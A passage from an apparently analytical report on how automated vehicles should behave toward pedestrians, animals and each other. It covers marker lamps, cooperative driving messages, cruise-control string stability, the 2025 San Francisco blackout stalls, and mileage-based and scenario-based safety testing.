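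Even a rare fault would then matter. If a fleet gave a million such signals a day and one in 100,000 was wrong, there would be ten false signals a day. If a third of the people who saw them stepped out, about three people a day would walk in front of a moving car.

Souman and colleagues collected guidelines from earlier research for limiting the problems. One is that a display should show what the vehicle intends to do, not tell pedestrians what to do. The reason is clearest when several people see the same message. For example, a robotaxi might stop for a woman with a pushchair and display a walking figure. A boy on the opposite pavement also sees it and steps into the other lane, where a human driver has not stopped. A message that the robotaxi is stopping would have been true for both of them, although the boy might still have misunderstood it.

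The guidelines also advise against text, because people may not know the language and text is hard to read from a distance. ISO's standard for visual displays recommends letters that span 20 to 22 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), which is more than half a metre high at 88 metres. One experiment that Souman and colleagues describe found that letters 17 to 20 centimetres high were sufficient, but even a short sentence in letters that size would not fit across the front of a car. Symbols can be smaller. Neither text nor symbols help a blind pedestrian, so the guidelines recommend sound as well.

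ISO's 2018 technical report on external displays, ISO/TR 23049, lists what a vehicle might communicate, such as its speed, its intentions and whether it has recognised somebody. According to Souman and colleagues, the report contains no standards for developers or criteria for evaluation. ISO was preparing two further reports, on design and on evaluation methods, when they wrote.

Researchers have proposed a test, summarised by Souman and colleagues, in which at least 20 participants watch an approaching vehicle and say what it will do next. The pass mark is 85% correct answers, or 17 out of 20. But a result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 62% to 97% of the public understanding the display. The pass mark also counts all mistakes equally, although someone who wrongly expects the vehicle to stop may be hit, whereas wrongly expecting it to drive on causes only a few seconds'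 delay.

SAE's J3134 specifies the colour, a blue-green usually called turquoise, of a marker lamp that shows only that an ADS is driving. In December 2023, Nevada and California allowed Mercedes-Benz to use such lamps, though California allowed them only on test vehicles. In October 2026, a UN task force presented the first draft of an international regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require lamps at the front and rear of any vehicle with an ADS and make side lamps mostly optional. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's forum on traffic rules. The task force is to prepare an official document for the next session.

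Under the draft, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. An unlit lamp would therefore suggest a human driver only in countries that require the lamps. Trailers hide the rear lamp of the lorry towing them, so one proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would add foldable reflective markers to trailers.

Japan wants the draft finished without delay and argues that the lamps would improve social acceptance and help with traffic management and enforcement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported showing whether a vehicle is driving itself. It also reports a Chinese survey of 4,865 people in which 83.6% favoured marker lamps, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the vehicle.

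The Chinese survey also asked how people would react to an automated vehicle. Of the drivers, 64.0% agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from it, while 78.1% of cyclists would slow down and 72.3% of pedestrians would hesitate. People often misjudge how they will behave, and they may get used to such vehicles. But if about two in three drivers did change lanes, the lamp would cause a lane change in most encounters on a busy motorway, and each lane change carries its own risk of a crash.

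The UN rules adopted in June 2026 do not cover other external signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed them among the subjects missing from its original texts and has since added them to its second-phase work list. The agenda for the first session of that phase, on 7–11 December 2026, includes interactions with other road users (GlobalAutoRegs). The group has not yet decided whether to require, permit or restrict such signals.

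### If the vehicle always gives way

Souman and colleagues mention a worry about marker lamps that applies to automated vehicles in general. People may bully a vehicle if they know it will always stop for them. We can see why in a small game where a pedestrian and a car reach the same place at the same time, away from any marked crossing. The table gives their payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. For illustration, a crash counts as 60,000 lost seconds for each.

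| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −6, −6 | −5, 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −5 | −60,000, −60,000 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian waits and the car goes, or the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If the chance that the car keeps going is p, a pedestrian who steps out loses 60,000·p seconds on average, and one who waits loses 5·p + 6·(1 − p). Stepping out is better if p is below about one in 10,000. A human driver may be late, drunk or looking at a phone, so waiting makes sense. If an ADS is certain to stop, p is zero and stepping out makes sense every time.

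Adam Millard-Ball analysed a game of this kind in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave "with impunity" around automated vehicles, which would slow the vehicles down in cities and could discourage people from using them. A 2-kilometre trip at 30 km/h takes four minutes. If 20 people step out in front of the car and each delays it by 5 seconds, the trip takes about 40% longer.

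Millard-Ball also thought this could help cities become more pedestrian-oriented. A street that people can cross wherever they like may be worth the extra 100 seconds, so whether the vehicle's disadvantage is a problem is a political question.

The prediction that pedestrians will exploit automated vehicles has limits. No vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can stop for somebody who steps out 5 metres in front of it, so pedestrians can exploit one only from further away. They also have to know that no human is driving, which a marker lamp would show them.

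There is some evidence that people take advantage of automated vehicles' caution. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car to keep it from leaving while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number. But this was deliberate harassment, which is less common than ordinary road crossing. People in the Ghost Driver study behaved much as they would with any car, and the Chinese respondents expected to be more cautious around automated vehicles. Neither result is conclusive, because Millard-Ball's argument is about what people learn over years. Researchers could test it by counting how often people step out in front of automated and ordinary cars at the same crossings over several years, in cities with large robotaxi fleets.

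One response would be to let vehicles drive more assertively. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018), by Charles Fox and colleagues, examines what this would involve by modelling an encounter between a vehicle and a person as a series of small moves. If the two can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for each includes some chance of letting a collision happen. A regulator could hardly approve a vehicle that sometimes chooses not to stop for a person, and the UN ban on causing collisions rules it out.

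A vehicle can behave assertively and still be able to stop. At 20 km/h, with a half-second response and braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needs 5 metres to stop. It can therefore roll steadily towards a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, and brake only if she has stepped out by the time it is a little more than 5 metres away. This bluff will work only until people learn that the vehicle always stops. It may also frighten people who cannot hurry.

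Assertiveness towards other drivers is easier to justify. A car joining a motorway often has to take a gap that makes the driver behind slow down slightly, and if it waits for a perfect gap, it may get stuck on the ramp. Waymo told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive to cope with San Francisco's busy streets. The draft UN regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance that this clause should allow normal interaction even when other road users technically have to adapt their speed, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance's examples include using ramps and waiting at turns across oncoming traffic.

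That wording would permit ordinary assertiveness without requiring it. A standard could go further and limit how long a vehicle may hold up others at a junction when there are usable gaps in traffic, as long as it also limited how hard the vehicle may make another driver brake. It would be better not to permit any behaviour that relies on frightening pedestrians. If delays became serious, a city could add crossings with signals or put barriers along the busiest roads.

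### Who counts as another road user

Toddlers and deer cannot read a lamp or work out from a car's braking that it will stop. UN experts postponed the question of animals in May 2026, and their July session had three papers that would add animals to the guidance document. The first, on GlobalAutoRegs, describes two classes of other road user: people who use the road intentionally and know the rules, and sentient beings, such as children and animals, that may be in a vehicle's path but cannot be expected to respond predictably to its signals. Manufacturers would address both in the safety case.

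The second paper would add animals to the examples of driving situations and test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs). The third would add children and animals to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including those underneath the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs).

The group accepted numerous changes to the guidance in July, but there is no sign that it has changed the definition. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the July session and the second-phase work list do not mention animals, and neither does the December agenda. Even if the group adopts the proposed wording, manufacturers will have no new obligations, because the guidance explains existing requirements and cannot add to them.

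The experts who asked about insects raised a fair concern, since every requirement that mentions other road users would apply to whatever the definition includes. But a broad definition can still allow different duties towards different road users. A requirement could set a minimum size of animal that the vehicle must detect, and let it brake for small animals only as hard as is safe for the traffic behind. Manufacturers already have good reason to avoid large animals, because hitting a moose can kill the people in the car. The dispute therefore matters most for small animals, because hitting them does not endanger anyone in the vehicle.

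In October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat that had gone under the car while it was stopped. A duty to check underneath before moving off would be hard to meet, because the sensors on most vehicles cover little of that space. But it would protect a child who had crawled under a car after a ball, and it might have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman trapped beneath it in 2023.

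## Automated vehicles dealing with one another

An automated vehicle can treat another as ordinary traffic, exchange radio messages with it or, if both belong to the same operator, take instructions from a shared control centre. Each arrangement can fail in ways that a test of a single vehicle would miss.

### Two polite vehicles

An ADS can treat another automated vehicle as ordinary traffic, watching it and predicting its movements as it would with a human driver. This needs no new equipment and can be used between any two makes. It usually works, but software may lack the informal ways people have of settling who goes first.

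Suppose four automated cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same time, one from each direction, in a country where drivers give way to the right. Each has a car on its right, so each must wait. Human drivers would wave somebody through, but cars that only follow the rule will stay there until a remote employee intervenes.

Two automated cars can deadlock where parked vehicles narrow a street to one lane, if each waits for the other to come through. A fixed time limit doesn't help if both run the same software, because both might set off after three seconds, detect each other moving and stop again. Computer networks avoid a similar problem by making each machine wait for a random time. If each car waits for a random time of up to 4 seconds and needs half a second to detect that the other has started, they clash in about 23% of attempts. Three clashes in a row happen about 1.3% of the time.

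The valet parking rules that the European Commission added in March 2026 include a test in which another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the automated one and then drives through. An automated car could therefore pass even if it would wait forever for another car that was also giving way.

Two makers can also choose assumptions that clash. IEEE 2846 lets each maker decide how hard the car in front might brake. Suppose one maker assumes at most 6 metres per second squared, and its own car can be relied on to brake at least that hard. At 72 km/h, with the other values from the earlier example, the RSS formula gives a gap of 13.7 metres. But the car ahead, which another maker designed to stop as quickly as possible, brakes at 9 metres per second squared for a pedestrian. In the worst case, the car behind hits it at about 37 km/h. The RSS guarantee that no collision will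 occur if everyone complies fails here because the two companies complied using different numbers. Neither company's own tests would reveal the problem if the target vehicles braked only as hard as that company had assumed. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum values, as suggested earlier.

### One merge with four kinds of message

Messages could settle some of these questions in advance. SAE's J3216 sorts cooperation between machines into four classes, from A to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, describes cooperation as increasing with each class.

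For example, an automated lorry is joining a motorway at 90 km/h, its top speed, and has to move over in 6 seconds. An automated car in the nearest lane is travelling at the same speed, 10 metres behind the lorry. The lorry needs a gap of 20 metres. A noise barrier hides the two vehicles from each other until 3 seconds before the merge.

In class A, status-sharing, the car broadcasts its position and speed. This gives the lorry 6 seconds' notice of the car instead of 3, but the lorry still has to predict what the car will do. If it predicts that the car will hold its speed, it has to merge behind the car. A 16-metre lorry would have to brake to about 30 km/h to do that, which is dangerously slow for joining a motorway.

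In class B, intent-sharing, the car also broadcasts its plan. If the car is about to move into the middle lane, the lorry can carry on at 90 km/h. If the car plans to stay where it is, the lorry can at least determine that it must brake. The car does not have to change its plan to accommodate the lorry.

In class C, agreement-seeking, the lorry asks the car to make room. The car could brake at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then hold its new speed. It would drop back 1 metre in the first second and 2 metres in each of the next five, so the gap would grow to 21 metres. The car may refuse, perhaps because a motorcyclist is close behind it. In some protocols, the car never explicitly accepts. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) explains that vehicles then have to infer agreement from signs such as a change in the other vehicle's planned path.

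In class D, prescriptive cooperation, a roadside computer instructs the car to slow down, and the car complies without negotiating. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this kind and a procedure for testing it in simulation and on a track. *CoSafe* (2026) proposes a more limited role for the roadside computer. Each vehicle would run its own driving system, and the computer would send a safe path only to vehicles whose plans it assessed as unsafe.

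Knowing other vehicles' plans could make agreements between vehicles much more reliable. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated lane changes on a motorway with three lanes in each direction. A vehicle that wanted to change lanes repeated its request every tenth of a second and gave up if it had no reply after one second. The simulations compared vehicles that predicted their neighbours would hold their speed with vehicles that knew their neighbours' plans. Knowing the plans raised the share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% with 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and from 41% to 79% with 25. The failures were late or abandoned manoeuvres, not crashes.

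These figures are close to a best case. The shared plans came from the same model that moved the simulated vehicles, hardly any messages were lost, and no vehicle could start a negotiation within 500 metres of another negotiation. Real vehicles also have to change their plans unexpectedly, for example when a child runs into the road.

The message standards also allow mismatches. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues report that the sender's plan is optional in SAE's manoeuvre messages. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was still discussing this for its own manoeuvre messages, although it had decided to let vehicles add a planned path to their routine status messages. Two vehicles could therefore both follow a standard while one waits for a plan that the other never sends.

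### Late, false and missing messages

If the reply took the full second the protocol allows, the car would have only five seconds to drop back, and the gap would reach 19 metres instead of 21, just short of what the lorry needs. A delayed status message is easier to deal with if it includes the time it was sent, because the receiver can then work out how far a vehicle travelling at a steady speed has moved since, though not whether it has started to brake.

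False messages are worse. If a faulty satellite receiver places the car 20 metres too far back, the lorry will calculate a gap of 30 metres and could move over into a gap that is really 10 metres. A digital signature would show that the message came from a genuine car, but not that the position was right. The lorry can infer very little from receiving no message, because a motorcycle or a 15-year-old van will usually send nothing. If 10% of vehicles had the equipment, both vehicles would have it in only about 1% of chance meetings.

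For these reasons, the standards treat messages as an addition to competent driving. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) says it is not meant to suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) requires all participants to drive competently whatever others do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) adds that a vehicle may fail to follow a plan it has agreed to. The lorry can use the agreement to learn where a gap should appear, but it must check with its own sensors that the gap is there.

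A requirement could go further and let a message make a vehicle more cautious than its sensors justify, but never less. Until its sensors confirm a reported obstacle, the vehicle should only slow gently, because one false message might cause a pile-up if it could trigger full braking.

Automated valet parking is an exception, because the car may depend on sensors and computers in the building. The European Commission requires the maker to ensure that outside information is available, compatible and secure, and its tests include cutting the wireless connection while the car is driving. This dependence is easier to accept in a car park than on a motorway, because a stopped car there seldom endangers anyone. The rules also limit these cars to 30 km/h, from which they can stop in about 9 metres.

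### Braking that grows down a line

Cars in a line can avoid colliding and still each brake harder than the car ahead. When the first car slows slightly, the second may slow a little more to restore its gap, and the third even more. Engineers call a line "string stable" if such disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used a common model of cruise control that keeps a gap to the car in front. Leaving out the sensor delay that they also included, it is:

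acceleration = k₁·(s − η − h·v) + k₂·(u − v)

The symbols mean:

- s, the current gap, and η (the Greek letter eta), the gap at a standstill
- v, the car's speed, and u, the speed of the car in front
- h, the time gap the car tries to keep, in seconds
- k₁, how strongly it reacts to a wrong gap
- k₂, how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed

Suppose the front car's speed rises and falls in a regular wave, and ω (omega) is 2π divided by the time each wave takes. The model gives the size of the following car's swing, divided by the size of the front car's, as:

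√[ (k₁² + k₂²·ω²) / ( (k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁·h + k₂)²·ω² ) ]

The line is string stable if this ratio never exceeds 1, however slow or fast the wave. Squaring and simplifying turns that into a condition on the settings:

k₁·h² + 2·k₂·h ≥ 2

One example in the paper uses a time gap of 1.5 seconds and sets both k₁ and k₂ to 0.2. The left side is then 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the line is unstable. The worst wave lasts about 21 seconds, and each car's swing is 12% larger than that of the car ahead. A swing of 10 km/h therefore grows to 22 km/h by the seventh follower.

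Raising k₂ to 0.6 brings the left side to 2.25. The same wave then shrinks by about 8% from car to car, and the seventh follower's speed varies by less than 6 km/h. Lengthening the time gap to 2.4 seconds while keeping the other original settings would also work, but each car would take up about 25 metres more road at 100 km/h.

Gunter and colleagues drove seven different 2018 cars from two makes behind a lead car, fitted the model to each and found all seven string unstable. They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leader. A disturbance of 6 mph (about 10 km/h) grew to 25 mph (40 km/h), equivalent to growth of about 23% from each car to the next, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off. Engineers had long known about the problem. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) quotes a prediction from a 2003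 study that the systems then on sale would overshoot substantially.

All these cars had driver assistance, not an ADS, and newer software may do better. Human drivers also cause traffic jams when nothing is blocking the road. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single automated vehicle smoothed out the stop-and-go waves on a circular track, so an ADS could make traffic better or worse, depending on how it is tuned.

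The European Commission's 2022 rules require an automated driving system to anticipate other road users so that its speed control is stable and gentle, and to avoid disrupting traffic flow. This wording fits string stability, which means that changes in speed don't grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next, but it sets no numerical limit on that growth. Adding one would be fairly simple, because a tester needs only to vary a lead car's speed and compare the size of its speed changes with the follower's. Of the problems between vehicles, this is probably the easiest to turn into a pass mark.

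### Platoons of mixed brands

In a platoon, vehicles follow each other closely to save road space and fuel. Cars that rely on their own sensors cannot hold a fixed short distance without becoming string unstable, as Gunter and colleagues note, but connected vehicles can.

The close gap also makes the connection critical. Suppose two automated lorries are travelling at 80 km/h, 10 metres apart, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If a message makes the second lorry brake a tenth of a second after the first, the delay uses up 2.2 metres of the gap. If the message fails and the second lorry takes half a second to respond to its own sensors, the delay uses up 11.1 metres and the second lorry hits the first at about 9 km/h, which is a serious crash when the lorries are loaded. A platoon that loses its messages therefore has to open its gaps immediately, before any lorry needs to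 brake.

One manufacturer can design the whole system for a platoon of its own lorries. In a platoon of mixed brands, messages must have the same meaning for every lorry, including how hard and how soon to brake. The European Commission left a common data format for such platoons out of its 2022 rules because standards bodies were still working on one. The 2026 amendment adds detailed rules for valet parking but no platooning format. SAE and ETSI have since worked on general messages for coordinating manoeuvres, which could carry some of the information a platoon needs. A common format alone would not determine who must leave room for the lorry with the weakest brakes.

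### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

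Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained what had happened. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mostly on the scale of the power cut. It did not say how many cars had stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings don't show how often the system failed.

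A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. They keep up with 1,100 requests an hour, but at 1,500 the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits 15 minutes. This fits Waymo's statement that the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised people to stay at home. Waymo paused its service. Its central control had contributed to the problem, but it also helped to end it by instructing the cars to pull over and bringing them back to the depots in waves. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) would place such instructions from a fleet's control centre in class D.

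Hoodline (2025) reported that city officials sharply criticised the stalled cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) added that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. A company can shorten a backlog by hiring staff or reducing the number of questions, but neither helps a car that cannot reach the staff.

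Waymo said it was updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and to keep updating its training for first responders, whose complaints about blocked streets extend well beyond this incident. Fewer requests for human checks would certainly have shortened the queue. But the cars would also cross with less human oversight, and they would have to receive information about a power cut over a network that may also be down. It would be safer if a car could infer a power cut after passing several dark signals in a row, and could always get out of the traffic lane without help.

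### Limits on fleet-wide failure

Average reliability is a poor measure of this danger, because cars with the same individual records can stall separately or all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis is stalled for one hour in every thousand. If they stall independently, about one is stalled at any moment on average, and the chance that ten or more are stalled at once is about one in nine million. If a common cause stalls them all together, the city has no stalled cars for 999 hours and 1,000 in the next.

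The European Commission's 2022 rules require an ADS to handle critical scenarios, including connection failures and miscommunication, and a vehicle to respond safely to its own faults. But these performance requirements apply to each vehicle separately and do not limit how many may stop at once. No regulator appears to require different makers to test their vehicles against one another. Under type approval, an authority examines one vehicle type at a time, so it need not consider how different types interact.

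An authority could ask for a simulation of the whole fleet with every traffic signal out and the remote link slow or down. It could then limit how many cars may block a traffic lane in any one district for more than, say, five minutes. Simulations could also test how cars from different makers interact if each company supplied its driving software in a sealed form that others could run but not inspect. A few hundred staged encounters at narrow streets and junctions would probably expose the most common deadlocks.

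Releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first would also limit the damage from many faults, though urgent safety fixes would then take longer to reach the whole fleet. A staged release would not have prevented the stalls in December, because the procedure for dark signals had already worked in smaller power cuts and failed only when much of the fleet needed it at once. Limits for each company might not be enough either, because if several fleets depend on the same mobile network and it fails, they could block a street together even though each stays within its own limit.

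## Testing behaviour before and beyond the test track

Under the cut-in formula in UN Regulation No. 157, a lane-keeping system closing on another car at 10 metres per second must avoid a collision if that car cuts in more than 11.8 metres ahead. Few behavioural requirements are this clear, but an authority still has to find out whether a particular vehicle meets this one on real roads, and no single kind of test is enough to do that.

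On a test track, engineers can steer a soft dummy car into the lane 12 metres ahead of a vehicle and see whether the vehicle hits it. The tyres, brakes and sensors are real, so the result is hard to dispute. But a vehicle that fails one run in five still has a 51% chance of passing three in a row. A dummy also doesn't behave like a real driver, who might hesitate halfway across the line. Track tests play a supporting role in the new UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a June 2026 proposal, most of the detailed track provisions apply when somebody conducts or requires confirmatory track testing.

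### Miles without a failure

The obvious alternative is to let the vehicle drive in ordinary traffic until it has encountered enough of every kind of situation. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far it would have to drive.

Suppose a vehicle's chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is R. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−R·n) when R is very small. If this chance is only 5% and the vehicle gets through the n miles anyway, its true rate is probably lower than R. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, the distance follows from

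e^(−R·n) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/R

With C at 0.95, −ln(1 − C) is about 3.0. Dividing that by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives an n of about 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during those miles would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Showing an improvement on human drivers takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles to show a 50% lower death rate (Volvo) and 30 billion to show a 99.9% lower one (Mobileye). It criticises such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate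 when there are very few crashes.

Testing even a single requirement this way would take an impractical amount of driving. If cut-ins caused 2% of road deaths, showing that an ADS handles them as safely as people do would take almost 14 billion miles without a fatal cut-in. The formula also holds only if nothing changes during those miles, so a software update should in principle restart the count.

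None of this was new in 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND work ignored two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman called the RAND work dated because researchers have since found many reasons why such a calculation may not show that a vehicle is acceptably safe.

### Crash rates beside human drivers'

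Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but they had been involved in fatal crashes. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers. The comparison uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every operator and counts crashes regardless of fault.

The human baseline is the average driver of a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. Its figures imply that its cars had 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. They also imply 183 crashes with any reported injury, instead of about 1,024.

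The injury baseline is corrected for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Waymo developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anybody can download the data. The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents involving automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They did not correct the human figures. After excluding incidents on private property and similar cases, they answered yes or maybe for 22% of the rest. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these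 crashes.

Another comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, uses insurance claims, which reflect who had to pay. The study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Who produced it | Driverless miles | Outcome | Human baseline | Reduction (95% interval) |
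|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | Average driver, same areas | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–24 | Crash worth reporting to the police | Police-reported crashes, same urban areas | 68% (60–75%) |
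| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | All drivers | 92% (significant) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | Drivers of the newest cars | 90% (significant) |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated from its crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. They reflect only chance variation in those counts, not mistakes in choosing the baseline.

Three methods agree on a large reduction, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on the streets they use. But the methods are not fully independent. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since no law requires operators to publish theirs. Its results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

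About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that its reduction in crashes with deployed airbags is about as large, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Teoh and colleagues caution that performing better than the average human driver does not make a vehicle "safe". A stricter comparison would use attentive, sober drivers, but Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. In 2022, the European Commission defined unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. For a robotaxi, that suggests a comparison with taxis, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi crashes and mileage either.

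### What crash records reveal about cut-ins

Crash records are much less informative about a single requirement. In Waymo's comparison, the category closest to cut-ins is sideways contact between vehicles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 12 injury crashes and average drivers would have had 68. Either vehicle might have been changing lanes. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about the motorway cut-ins covered by the formula in Regulation No. 157.

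Small choices of definition can reverse a result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types across all American operators, which does not require mileage data. When any towed vehicle counted as a sign of severity, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of the automated cars' more serious crashes as of human drivers'. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, the share fell to about a third of the human one. Companies often tow an automated car because it cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight.

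Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes. These shares don't show how many crashes there were.

Waymo's results also do not carry over to other companies. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin between July and November 2025, even with safety monitors on board. The article compares this with one crash every 200,000 miles for human drivers, but the comparison is unfair because the nine include an animal strike and a bump in a parking lot, which seldom appear in police data. Still, nothing in the article suggests that Tesla's cars were as safe as Waymo's.

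### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

By late August 2026, three fatal collisions had involved Waymo's cars, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The Waymo car was empty each time, and nobody considered it at fault. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into the back of stopped traffic that included a Waymo car. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo car that was slowing to turn. In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver struck a pedestrian, whose body hit the side of a Waymo car.

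Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Waymo's cars had been in two. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 fatal crashes over that distance could have two by chance, and that range includes six. Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could therefore be much lower than human drivers' or the same. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

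If no fourth fatal crash occurs, the interval will exclude the human rate after about 400 million miles. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and would reach that point in early 2027 at the same pace. Even then, the result would apply to the mix of software versions that drove those miles, not to the version an authority has to approve.

### One cut-in, a billion versions

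Scenario-based testing starts from situations rather than miles driven. Till Menzel, Gerrit Bagschik and Markus Maurer described three levels of detail for scenarios in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values, such as a closing speed of 0 to 15 metres per second and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 12 metres, so that a machine can run it.

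Concrete scenarios multiply quickly. Ten values each for the vehicle's speed, the closing speed, the gap and the other car's sideways speed give 10,000 scenarios, which would take a track team 2,500 hours at 15 minutes a run. Adding five more parameters with ten values each, such as the other car's size, how hard it brakes after moving in, the grip of the road, the light and the distance to the vehicle behind, gives a billion. Driving them all at ten seconds each would take 317 years, but a thousand computers simulating them at ten times real speed could finish in 12 days.

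Even a billion test points leave gaps where a fault can go undetected. Suppose a vehicle hits any car that cuts in less than 14 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but the rule requires it to avoid a collision from 11.8 metres. If the tests use steps of 5 metres, the vehicle crashes at 10 metres, which the rule allows, and passes at 15, so the tests miss the failures between 11.8 and 14 metres. It works better to have software search for the point where passing turns into failing, and then test closely around it.

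ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, narrows the task to crashes that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Drafters can use traffic recordings to decide what is foreseeable and a careful-driver model to decide what is preventable. Suppose 99.9% of recorded cut-ins leave a gap of more than 6 metres. Under such a model, a vehicle closing at 10 metres per second must avoid a crash if the gap is at least 11.8 metres. Between 6 and 11.8 metres, it is only expected to make the crash less severe. Gaps under 6 metres are outside the test. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a fleet that met a million cut-ins a day would meet about 1,000 that the test excludes.

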